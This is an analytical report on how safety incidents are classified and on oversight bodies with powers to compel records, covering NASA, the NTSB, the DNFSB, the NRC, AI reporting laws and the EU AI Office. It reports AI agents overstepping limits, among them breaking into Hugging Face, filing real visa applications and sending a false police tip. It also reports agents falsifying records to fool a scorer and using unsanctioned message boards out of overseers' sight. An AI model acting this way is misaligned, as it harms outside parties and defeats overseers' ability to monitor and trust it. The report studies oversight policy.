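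Managers may also be reluctant to use a single grave label that covers very different events. Challenger and Columbia were Type A mishaps, but so was a NASA research plane's recent wheels-up landing, in which nobody was hurt. Isaacman had to explain that he was not comparing Starliner with the shuttle disasters. A programme manager who expects the press to make that comparison has a reason to look for a milder label.

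Starliner's earlier flights also show that promptly classifying an event as a close call does not ensure a thorough investigation. NASA called the 2019 flight a high-visibility close call. Ten thrusters failed on that flight, but the joint NASA and Boeing review team had three other problems to examine, two software errors and a loss of communication (NASA). Three more thrusters failed on the second uncrewed flight in 2022. Isaacman said the investigations of the two flights had often stopped at or before the immediate cause, or had accepted a fault as unexplained.

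The panel wants NASA to rewrite its rule so that any event affecting the safety of a crew or spacecraft clearly requires a prompt declaration. SpaceQ quotes the panel as finding that NASA's silence "contradicted the intent" of the existing rule, which suggests that the rule left managers some discretion. Isaacman, by contrast, said the flight clearly met the criteria for Type A. Both can be true, because managers still have to be willing to apply the criteria, even when they are clear.

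A panel member said at a public meeting, reported by Spaceflight Now in the summer of 2026, that NASA has since changed how the programme divides responsibilities during missions. Starliner will not carry astronauts again until 2028, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026).

### What AI companies must report

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The statute recognises four kinds:

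- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and outside any test designed to provoke such deception.

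A catastrophic risk here means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The summary *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* adds that the harm must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a model committing a crime autonomously, or loss of control. Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

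At a state hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" (Mission Local). The first three kinds of incident clearly don't fit, because nobody died or was injured and there is no sign of damage on the scale of a catastrophe. The fourth might, because METR and Redwood found that some agents had falsified their own records to fool a scorer during a test of hacking skill that was not designed to provoke deception. The state would still have had to conclude that this showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which people could reasonably dispute.

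The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million from a developer that breaks the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. That is small compared with what an embarrassing report might cost a large AI company. The penalty also doesn't apply to events below the threshold.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, sets a much shorter deadline. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one occurred, though the deadline matters less if a company can take its time deciding whether an event qualifies. The act was not due to take effect until 1 January 2027, so it could not have applied to the break-in.

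The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold for reporting than California's law. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, also covers serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model.

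OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face break-in. But according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, EU rules don't require an independent outside investigation, or require developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

### The White House steps in

The US federal government began building its own reporting system in October 2026. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to report any incident with their models at once and to repair the damage fast. There was no settled way to make such reports, and a few days later the task force asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, to design a system for them.

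The next day three federal agencies published guidance on incidents during the training and testing of advanced AI agents. The guidance is voluntary but much broader than California's law. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the controls its operator set up to limit the task or preserve human oversight. An incident can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. An event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident counts as a near miss. The agencies have set up channels for sharing information about control incidents and near misses.

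The guidance also separates control incidents from ordinary cyberattacks. If an outsider uses hidden instructions to trick an agent into misbehaving, that is not primarily a control incident, because someone directed the behaviour. The Hugging Face break-in would probably count as both, since OpenAI's agents crossed their boundaries on their own and Hugging Face's servers were the target.

### Twenty visa applications

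The task force made its demand after Anthropic disclosed an episode that is a good test of these definitions. The company had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

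The applications caused no injury and probably cost the department very little, so they fall far short of California's harm threshold and almost certainly of the EU's. They would also rank below a Type D mishap in NASA's cost table.

Hoefer thinks the episode looks much like a control incident, because the model was supposed to work in a practice environment and crossed into a live government process. That seems right, though the definition leaves room for argument. Twenty unprocessed forms may not be "significant". And if the practice page was broken, a company could argue that the episode was a faulty test in which the model went too far in being helpful but never got past any control.

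The label affects which records an investigator would want. If the test was faulty, its configuration and a few error logs should be enough. If the model crossed a boundary, the transcripts matter much more, because its written reasoning might show whether it had identified the website as real. An investigator would also ask why the behaviour appeared in both May and August, and whether anyone noticed it the first time. The answers would be about the company's monitoring, and they might matter more than the applications did.

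In a second episode that Anthropic disclosed, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticised the delay. A reporting deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident would not have shortened the two months before detection. Requiring companies to search for such incidents would address that longer delay, but it is harder to write into law than a deadline.

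### Who should pull the trigger?

The operator, the organisation that runs the technology, usually has the best information. Anthropic could connect 20 stray applications to its own tests, which the State Department would have struggled to do. NASA also had the best information about Starliner, but concern for the programme's reputation interfered with its decision. Isaacman may have found it easier to correct that decision because he had not been in charge during the flight.

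Operators also have legal reasons to keep quiet. Hoefer points out that a candid report may record what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which is as useful for suing the company as for preventing the next failure. California's lawsuit against OpenAI is unlikely to have eased operators' fear of being sued.

A regulator, rather than the company, can have the power to decide that an event was a mishap. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, counts an event as a mishap if it carried a high risk of death or serious injury "as determined by the FAA", even if nobody was hurt. A malfunction of a safety-critical system also counts, so a thruster failure like Starliner's would very likely qualify on a flight covered by these rules.

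That kind of discretion is useful only if the regulator hears about the event. A rocket that explodes over the sea is hard to hide, but an AI agent can break out of its test environment without anyone outside the company noticing. An AI regulator with the FAA's discretion would still need companies to report such events, or a way to find them itself.

Outsiders can report an event that affects them. Hugging Face announced the break-in five days before OpenAI said its agents were responsible. GovAI notes that the public learned of recent AI incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, breached companies and government evaluators. SB 53 requires a way for any member of the public to report a critical safety incident, according to CalMatters.

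But outsiders see only what becomes visible outside the company. No customer or neighbour could have reported, for example, that OpenAI's agents had been using unsanctioned message boards since May. Outsiders may also misread what they see, or have a grudge or a commercial interest. Their reports work better as a reason to ask questions than as proof that an accident has happened.

The system would therefore work best if operators had to report events, a regulator could overrule how they classified them, and outsiders checked both operators and regulator. If NASA's safety office could have declared the Starliner mishap without the programme's agreement, reputation would probably have influenced the decision less. But the office would still have been part of NASA, and its head would still have worked for the Administrator.

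### Missed events and needless inquiries

Lowering the threshold catches more warnings but also starts more inquiries that find nothing. With AI, the number of inquiries can quickly become unmanageable. Anthropic reported a rate of under 0.01% for Mythos 5.1's evasions of its safeguards, which would still allow up to 100,000 cases in a billion outputs.

To compare three possible rules, suppose a company's monitoring flags 200 cases a year in which an agent crossed a boundary, and ten of them point to a serious weakness. A full inquiry takes one investigator two weeks, and a quick check takes one working day. These numbers are invented.

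| Rule | Full inquiries | Serious weaknesses found | Needless inquiries | Investigator time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate only if someone was harmed | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 weeks |
| Investigate every case | 200 | 9 | 191 | 400 weeks |
| Check every case, then investigate the worst 30 | 30 | 8 | 22 | 100 weeks |

The first rule takes little work but misses nine of the ten weaknesses, because most of them have not hurt anyone yet. The second needs almost nine full-time investigators and still misses one weakness that was hard to spot. The third finds seven more weaknesses than the first for 96 extra weeks of work, or about 14 weeks each. Using the second rule instead of the third would take another 300 weeks of work and find one more weakness.

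Whether that last weakness is worth 300 weeks depends on what it could lead to. The time may well be justified if the weakness could let agents break into another company, but it would be better spent elsewhere if the weakness could only produce more unfinished visa forms. NASA's practice is closer to the third rule, since its training slides call for investigating every close call, with the type of investigation depending on the class.

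The third rule also depends heavily on who does the quick checks. If the company's own staff dismissed half of the serious cases to avoid embarrassment, the full inquiries would find four weaknesses instead of eight, and the company would appear to outsiders to have had a safer year.

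## Permanent bodies that can compel records before an accident

A company that checks its own near misses can make a dangerous year look safe, so some industries give part of that job to outsiders who do not need the company's permission. The United States has several permanent agencies that can demand records when nothing has gone wrong, and since August 2026 the European Union has had one for AI. By contrast, NASA's standing panel can advise at any time but cannot demand anything, and an accident board gets access to records only after a failure. The permanent agencies have had mixed results. For two decades, the NTSB gave the aviation regulator the same good advice, and the regulator did not take it. The US Energy Department is withholding records from its nuclear safety board despite a law that entitles the board to them.

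### The NTSB's powers

The NTSB began in 1967 as part of the new Department of Transportation. According to the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), Congress separated it from the department in 1974 and added duties, including special studies of safety problems and evaluations of other government agencies.

*Title 49* of the U.S. Code lets the NTSB hold hearings, take sworn testimony and issue subpoenas that a federal court can enforce. The NTSB can hold hearings for any of its duties, including special studies, so the wording does not seem to require a crash.

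A less familiar provision clearly applies even when there has been no crash. It lets the NTSB, after publishing a notice, open an inquiry into anything related to transport safety and order written answers by a deadline. The order can go to government bodies and to anyone who carries people or goods commercially, which includes airlines but probably not companies that only build aircraft. The NTSB must also let the public inspect the answers, so the provision is a poor way to learn trade secrets.

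In practice, the NTSB still does most of its work after accidents. It had 416 employees in September 2025 and takes on more than 1,300 domestic cases a year, so it relies heavily on the party system, in which companies involved in an accident lend it their specialists.

An agency with subpoena power can still have trouble getting records, because a company may be slow to supply them or may never have made them. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. Two months later the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told a Senate committee that Boeing had still not supplied records of the factory work on the panel or the names of the 25 people on the team responsible for doors. Boeing then supplied the names and said that if nobody had documented the panel's removal, there would be no documents to share.

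### Two decades of advice on traffic warnings

The NTSB had issued 15,682 safety recommendations by September 2025, but it cannot require anyone to follow them.

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 64 people on the jet and the three on the helicopter. The NTSB had long wanted aircraft to carry equipment, called ADS-B, that might have prevented the collision. ADS-B Out broadcasts an aircraft's position, and ADS-B In receives other aircraft's broadcasts and can show them to the pilots. The FAA has required ADS-B Out in most controlled airspace since 2020 but has never required ADS-B In.

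According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*, the NTSB had recommended ADS-B In several times over two decades, including after a 2019 mid-air collision near Ketchikan, Alaska. The NTSB had therefore identified the problem well before the Washington collision, partly from earlier crashes.

After the collision, the NTSB (2026) simulated what ADS-B In would have done. The jet's crew would have heard a first warning 59 seconds before impact, giving the helicopter's direction and distance, and a second at 35 seconds. Homendy told the Senate that the accident would not have happened if the jet had carried the equipment. This goes slightly beyond what the simulation can show, because the pilots would still have had to find and avoid the helicopter, though they would have had most of a minute to do it. The missing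 equipment was only part of the explanation. The NTSB blamed a helicopter route that ran too close to a runway, an overworked control tower and the Army's failure to warn its pilots about instrument errors. It listed the FAA's failure to act on earlier recommendations as a contributing factor.

The main objection to requiring ADS-B In was cost. Sam Graves, who chairs the House transportation committee, argued that a mandate would burden private pilots. Homendy answered that a portable receiver can cost as little as $400 and that fitting an airliner costs about $50,000. These figures are small compared with the loss of 67 lives, but the cheapest equipment may not provide the full benefit. The pilots' union wants ADS-B In built into the flight deck, with visual and audible alerts, so that pilots don't depend on portable devices.

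In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would require ADS-B In. The House committees introduced a weaker bill, the ALERT Act. In February 2026 the NTSB wrote to the committees' leaders that it could not support the House bill because the bill would not fully carry out the agency's recommendations. The committees rewrote it, and a month later *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026) said the new text would address those recommendations.

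Negotiators from both chambers agreed on the civilian provisions in November but were still arguing about military aircraft (Walsh, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, 2026). They settled the rest on 7 December (Senate Commerce Committee, *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT*, 2026). The agreed text is not yet law. It sets a 2031 deadline for ADS-B In, six years after the collision (Walsh, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act*).

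More access to records would have changed very little here, because the NTSB had already said publicly what it wanted the FAA to do. Its non-binding advice did have some effect after the collision, because Congress already had a specific proposal to work from and could turn to the NTSB as a respected judge of whether each bill was good enough.

### A safety board for nuclear weapons plants

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) oversees safety at the sites where the Energy Department makes and dismantles nuclear weapons and cleans up the waste. Congress created it in 1988. During the Cold War the government had shielded these sites from outside scrutiny, and workers and nearby communities suffered serious harm. The Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026) attributes the reform to public pressure and to revelations of reckless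 operations at the sites.

The board has powers that NASA's standing panel has always lacked. Title 42 of the U.S. Code allows it to issue subpoenas, station its own inspectors at any defence nuclear site and set reporting requirements that the Energy Secretary must follow. It also reviews the design of each new facility before construction starts, but it cannot delay the work.

The most important provision requires the Secretary to give the board "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, staff and information that it "considers necessary", so the board decides what it needs. The Secretary can refuse information only to a person who lacks the right security clearance or does not need the information for their duties. The Secretary must refuse written requests in writing when relying on those grounds, and the Secretary and the board must both report such refusals to Congress twice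 a year. The law is weaker on the private contractors that run the sites, which must cooperate only as far as their contracts require or they agree to.

The staff got most of their daily access without a formal demand. They read field offices' weekly and fortnightly reports, used the sites' databases and listened to calls on which managers discussed safety problems. In an April letter to the Energy Secretary, the DNFSB (2026) wrote that the department and its contractors had granted this kind of access "without hesitation" for more than three decades. Inspectors who hear about a problem early through routine reports and calls can ask for the right file, which helps when they don't know which documents exist.

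The board used its access to find problems before anyone was hurt. Workers had complained about quality checks on parts that keep nuclear explosives safe during assembly and dismantling at the Pantex Plant in Texas. The board investigated, and in October 2025 it sent the department 19 ways to improve safety. It required a response by 15 April 2026, but had not received one by July.

The board's advice, like the NTSB's, is not binding. The Secretary can reject a recommendation, and if the board repeats it, the Secretary makes the final decision. But the U.S. Code requires the Secretary to publish that decision with the reasons and send them to Congress. The department rejected a 2019 recommendation about tritium, a radioactive gas, at its Savannah River site in South Carolina. The board then required yearly reports on safety improvements there so it could keep monitoring the hazard. The report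 due in April 2026 did not arrive on time either.

### The 2018 order

In May 2018 the Energy Department adopted Order 140.1, which limited the board's access. At a hearing that August, the board's staff testified that they had since struggled to get information about a worker's complaint at Los Alamos and about safety at the plutonium facility there. Insurance Journal (2018) reported that department officials denied changing their approach to safety and refused to suspend the order.

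Congress sided with the board in December 2019, when it changed the board's right from "ready access" to "prompt and unfettered access" and limited the grounds for refusal. It also barred the board from publishing legally protected information about the department's internal deliberations, which implies that the board is entitled to see that information. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found that the department had wrongly tried, in its order, to give itself the power to decide what the board could see. The department replaced the order, and in 2022 the two sides signed an access agreement that Congress had requested.

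The new arrangement worked for a while. In July 2025 the DNFSB (2025) told Congress that the Secretary had not denied it anything in the previous six months.

### The refusals of 2026

By January 2026 the DNFSB was reporting delays, though still no formal refusals. On 10 March two senior Energy Department officials sent a memorandum instructing the managers of the nuclear sites not to give the board draft safety standards or internal deliberations. The officials also told them to refer to headquarters any request that might exceed the board's authority before answering it.

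The memorandum stresses that the board only advises and that the department is responsible for its own safety. It adds that the board has no authority over the safety of nuclear weapons themselves, or over facilities that are not both nuclear and for defence. The last point has some merit, since many sites contain a mixture of facilities and somebody has to decide which ones the board covers.

But the board has the stronger legal argument. The law entitles it to the information it considers necessary, and although one sentence excludes weapons safety, the next gives the board any weapons information it needs for its work. The 2019 changes also make it hard to argue that Congress wanted to keep internal deliberations from the board. If the department removes whatever it considers irrelevant before the board reads a document, the board cannot check that judgment.

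The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) listed eight explicit refusals in its July report to Congress and called its access problems "the most significant in its history". For instance, its staff could no longer listen to the safety calls, and reports from the Nevada site arrived with passages blacked out.

The most worrying case was at Pantex, where the board's staff asked for 33 documents on the electrical testers that workers use on nuclear explosives, because a stray current could be extremely dangerous. The agency that runs the weapons programme took part in two meetings, then paused its cooperation in March to consider whether the board had jurisdiction. The board could not complete the review, so nobody outside the department can tell whether the testers have a problem.

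*Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported in November that the board still could not get full access to the Nevada site.

### A board with one member

The board has five seats. It has lacked a quorum for some formal decisions since its chair, Joyce Connery, retired in January 2025, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). Another member's term ended that October, leaving only Patricia Lee, whose own term ends in October 2027. The president nominates members but has not put forward enough people to fill the seats.

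The board can still do a good deal without a quorum. Before leaving, the acting chair delegated some powers to senior staff, including the power to set reporting requirements. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) said that the board would continue its essential evaluations, including one of the Los Alamos plutonium facility. But some Energy Department officials have cited the missing quorum as a reason not to answer the board. Lee replied that the duty to cooperate does not depend on how many members the board has.

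A subpoena is the obvious next step, but Lee may not be able to issue one alone, because the law gives that power to the board or to a member the board has authorised. A judge might also hesitate to settle a dispute between two parts of the executive branch. In her April letter, Lee asked for a reply within 30 days and said she would otherwise tell Congress. The Secretary did not reply, and she told Congress. ExchangeMonitor's *DOE still restricting access to DNFSB, board says* (2026) noted that the department did not immediately respond to questions from the trade press either.

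The board has one of the strongest access laws in American government, and Congress strengthened it after the last dispute. But the department could still withhold records, at least for a time, because nobody with the power to force it to comply did so. A similar body for AI could face the same problem.

### Inspectors who work at the plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates civilian nuclear power and, unlike the NTSB and the DNFSB, can issue binding orders. In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and the NRC took over the regulation. The American Nuclear Society's *House E&C Democratic members question the DOE* (2025) covers a letter in which members of Congress recalled this conflict of interest.

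The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at power plants. They walk through the plant, watch tests, attend meetings and read the operator's records of faults. Under the commission's regulations, operators must give inspectors the same immediate access as regular employees and may not announce an inspector's arrival unless the inspector asks them to. The commission authorised the programme in 1977 and greatly expanded it after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

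Inspectors who work at a plant every day can still miss serious damage. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the cooling water. Resident inspectors had worked at the plant while the damage grew. The commission helped uncover it in time by telling plants of this type to check for cracks in the same area.

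In 2006 the operator of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the Nuclear Regulatory Commission when arguing that the plant could safely keep running, and it agreed to pay $28 million. Inspectors with free access to a plant may still depend on its staff to describe places that are too radioactive or awkward to visit often. Inspectors at an AI company would face a similar difficulty, because none could personally read more than a tiny part of its systems' transcripts.

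### The EU AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documents and other information it needs to check whether a developer is complying. If that information is not enough, or if the office is investigating serious risks across the EU, Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The office can ask for source code and for access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means.

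None of this requires an accident. A developer that refuses or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. California can seek at most $1 million for a breach of its AI reporting law.

The office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer who advises companies on compliance, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler warned that they were less simple than the title suggested. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, put the number of recipients at more than 30 and said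 that some questions concerned safety and others copyright. If that count is right, the office was using its powers mostly on companies that had not had a publicised accident.

In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The requests concerned the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The office sent them after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were not enough. Greg Casar had also found OpenAI's answers to Congress insufficient, but he could only write another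 letter.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The act mainly covers models that companies put on the EU market, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. If the act doesn't cover models used only internally, the EU's AI Office may be unable to demand records about some of the most capable systems until their developers put them on the market.

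The office's power to evaluate models also remains untested in public. Reported enforcement so far consists of requests for information, and neither the companies' answers nor any Article 92 evaluation has been published. It is too early to say whether the office will use its stronger powers or whether a company would resist them in court.

| Question | NTSB | DNFSB | NRC resident inspectors | EU AI Office |
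|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the documents? | The NTSB, with help from companies that join as parties | By law the board, but the Energy Department now filters them | The inspectors | The office |
| Can anyone punish a refusal? | Yes, a court can | By law a court can, but the board has one member and no quorum | Yes, the NRC can penalise the operator | Yes, with large fines |
| Can it interview staff, and with what protection? | Yes, and it can compel statements, but relevant parts become public | Yes, and it can compel sworn testimony | Yes, and federal law protects nuclear workers who report safety problems | Its main powers concern documents and models |
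| Can it test the technology? | Yes, it has its own laboratories | It can study sites and review designs | They watch the operator's tests | Yes, it can evaluate models |
| Who controls publication? | The NTSB, with limits on trade secrets | The board, except for classified and other protected information | The NRC | The Commission, with limits on trade secrets |
| When does the right begin? | At any time, though most cases follow an accident | At any time | At any time | At any time since 2 August 2026 |

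### Did it take a disaster to create them?

NASA's standing panel exists because of the Apollo 1 fire, but none of these four bodies got its basic powers because of a single catastrophe. In its summary of its own history, the NTSB does not link its creation or independence to a particular crash. Congress created the NRC to end a conflict of interest, although the Three Mile Island accident later led to more inspectors in the plants it regulates. The nuclear weapons board is the closest to an exception, but it was created in response to harm that had built up over decades, and Congress strengthened its access law in 2019 because of a dispute over records. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, two years before the Hugging Face break-in.

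Legislators have given outsiders compulsory access before an accident for aircraft, reactors, weapons plants and now AI models. Getting anyone to act on their findings is much harder. The FAA did not adopt the NTSB's advice on ADS-B In even after the collision near Ketchikan, and Congress came close to requiring it only after 67 more people had died.

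## Why deep access usually comes after a disaster

Many investigators have had to wait for a failure before they could get records. NASA opened its shuttle files widely only after it lost Challenger and Columbia, and OpenAI gave METR and Redwood its agents' transcripts only after the break-in at Hugging Face. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the EU AI Office, however, can demand records when nothing has gone wrong.

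There are plausible reasons why deep access usually comes after a disaster. Opening files is burdensome, so organisations resist until someone presses them, and the pressure is strongest after visible harm. Many legal powers begin only with an accident. Before an accident, nobody knows which records will matter, and organisations fear that opening their files would stop staff from speaking up or help people sue. Each of these claims is partly right, but there are major exceptions.

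### The cost of opening files

Deep access requires staff to find documents and explain them to outsiders, who may leak a trade secret or discover something embarrassing. After the Challenger accident, a committee of engineers and executives spent 14 months auditing how NASA judged the shuttle's risks. In the National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988), the committee's chairman thanked NASA and contractor employees for "often extending their already heavy workloads" to help. Such an audit mostly benefits other people, such as future crews, so a busy manager has little reason to volunteer for one.

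Outside pressure can make an agency more willing to release information. The Rogers Commission wrote that NASA began releasing a great deal of information about Challenger after the commission had started work and suggested that it do so.

Some organisations, however, give outsiders access without an accident, as four AI companies did for METR's Frontier Risk Report. They may have wanted the advice or the credibility, or hoped to head off regulation. The drawbacks of access still give organisations a reason to choose what outsiders see and to keep the right to withdraw, as those companies did.

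### Attention after visible harm

The political scientist John Kingdon studied why the US government takes up some problems and leaves others alone for years. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, summarise his answer as three fairly separate "streams": problems competing for attention, policies proposed as solutions, and politics, which includes the public mood and who holds power. When the three come together, they open a "policy window", a short period in which change is possible. Statistics about a problem are often not enough to open one. Sometimes it takes a "focusing event", such as a disaster that makes the problem impossible to ignore.

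Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, defined the idea precisely enough to measure it. His "potential focusing event" is sudden and fairly rare. It harms a particular place or community, or reveals possible future harm to one, and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time as the public. He calls it "potential" because nobody can know in advance how much attention it will attract.

The loss of Challenger fits this definition almost perfectly, but the O-ring damage that slowly accumulated before it does not fit at all. Similarly, OpenAI's agents had used unsanctioned message boards since May 2026, but members of Congress demanded the logs only after the break-in became public in July.

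Policy windows also close quickly. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019), a draft conference paper, describes a race in which advocates hurry to attach their preferred solution to the event, while opponents stall until people start thinking about the cost. An investigator who wants unusual access therefore has good reason to ask in the first few weeks. The Columbia board got its new charter within weeks, but Congress took almost three years to give future investigators subpoena power.

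Disasters lead to change less reliably than this account suggests. DeLeo and colleagues report that many bring no change, and that opportunities for change tend to come after repeated experience of a problem rather than a single event. The Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, but school shootings in the United States attract enormous attention and seldom change policy. Some laws passed after disasters only increase funding for existing programmes. This research doesn't specifically address access to records, so it explains why politicians start asking questions better than what they get to see.

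Opportunities for reform can also arise without a disaster. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) points out that after the Cold War ended, Congress set up a commission to rethink the intelligence agencies. She thinks AI developers' own alarm is now reason enough to set up one on AI.

Waiting for a disaster is also harmful because people under pressure may make poor use of what investigators find. NASA promised to make all the changes that the Columbia board wanted before the next flight. According to a later assessment posted on SpaceRef, this "may also have been a mistake" because NASA had not first compared those changes with the other risks it was tracking.

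### Laws that wait for an accident

The 2005 law on spaceflight investigations applies only after a loss, and most of the incidents that California's AI law covers require actual harm. An accident is an attractive trigger for lawmakers because it is easy to recognise, it limits how often the government can intrude, and few people will object to an investigation once someone has died.

But laws may require an accident before granting deep access largely because of when they are written. Lawmakers who have just watched a disaster tend to write rules for the next one. They can leave out the accident requirement when they want to, as they did for bodies such as the NTSB and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB).

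Congress had subpoena power long before the Challenger accident and could have used it in 1985 to demand the records on the booster joints. The House Committee on Science and Technology admitted in its report on the accident that it had perhaps taken each successful flight as a sign that everything behind the flight was sound. The committee wrote that it had seemed arrogant to interrogate "projects and programs that bring home repeated A's".

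### Which of the 3,233 waivers?

Before an accident, an outsider with access to every file still has to decide which ones to read. NASA kept a Critical Items List of shuttle parts whose failure could be disastrous. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found 5,396 entries on it, including 4,222 in the top category, where a failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. Of those 4,222, 3,233 were flying under waivers, and more than 36% of the waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

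Suppose NASA's standing panel had decided to check all 3,233 waivers. The following estimates assume that each of its nine members could spend 30 eight-hour days a year solely on waivers, for a total of 2,160 hours a year. They also assume how long each waiver would take to check.

| Assumed time per waiver | Total hours | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3,233 | 1.5 |
| 4 hours | 12,932 | 6 |
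| 16 hours | 51,728 | 24 |
| 15 minutes, then 4 hours on the most worrying tenth | About 2,100 | 1 |

Six years may be optimistic, because four hours is not long to understand a part, its test results and its flight history. NASA's review of every shuttle waiver after Columbia, including those for less critical parts, provides a rough check. Kelly (2005), in *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*, reported that the review took two years and cut the total from nearly 6,000 to about 500. Many of the discarded waivers were duplicates or covered parts that no longer flew. A panel could have skipped those quickly, so the last row of the table is not absurd.

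The count depends on the counting rules. Kelly put the number of waivers for critical systems at 1,672 when Columbia launched, about half the board's figure. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that Challenger had 748 parts in the most critical category with no backup, 617 of them under waivers. The National Research Council counted 2,369 top-category items before the accident, including parts that had backups, and expected 4,686 after NASA's review. Much of the increase came from new rules that made engineers list components separately. In the main engines' pumps and turbines, for example, the number rose from 8 to 67. The longer list therefore took more time to read but did not mean the shuttle was more dangerous.

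An accident leaves far fewer items to examine. After the Challenger accident, searchers recovered two large pieces of a booster joint. According to the House Committee on Science and Technology, the burns on them, together with photographs and data the shuttle had sent to the ground, overwhelmingly supported the conclusion that the joint had failed. The panel of nine could have spent 400 hours on this joint, 100 times the four-hour allowance, and finished in about ten weeks.

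The Columbia search was harder. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board closed more than 1,000 items on its charts of possible causes, even though film of the foam strike gave it an early lead and it could clear many systems because data showed them working until contact was lost. The board acknowledged in its chapter on other significant issues that the investigation did not immediately identify the causes. At four hours an item, 1,000 items would take the part-time panel almost two years, while the board's 120 staff could finish them in a week. So some of the advantage that people credit to the accident came from the number of investigators.

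Investigators can also narrow a search by ranking hazards before anything fails. The National Research Council compared the shuttle with nuclear power plants, where engineers may identify several million sequences of events that could melt the reactor core. Only 20 to 50 contribute significantly to the risk, and five to ten account for 90% of it. NASA formally treated all its top-category items as equally important. The council argued that this was dangerous because it distracted managers from the most likely failures. If a good ranking had reduced the list to 50 waivers, the panel could have spent four hours on each and finished in five weeks.

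A ranking depends on the files behind it, and the file on the booster joint was misleading. It dated from December 1982 and listed reasons to keep flying with the joint unchanged, including five shuttle flights without a leak and successful tests of 1,076 similar joints on the Titan rocket. The National Research Council found that the file omitted important differences between the two designs, a failure in one of the booster tests, and O-ring erosion on the second shuttle flight. Nobody had updated it with the damage found after 1982. A panel member who found this file in 1985 would probably have been reassured. Software that reads quickly, like the AI readers METR used on OpenAI's transcripts, would not have solved this problem unless it could also compare the file with the flight records.

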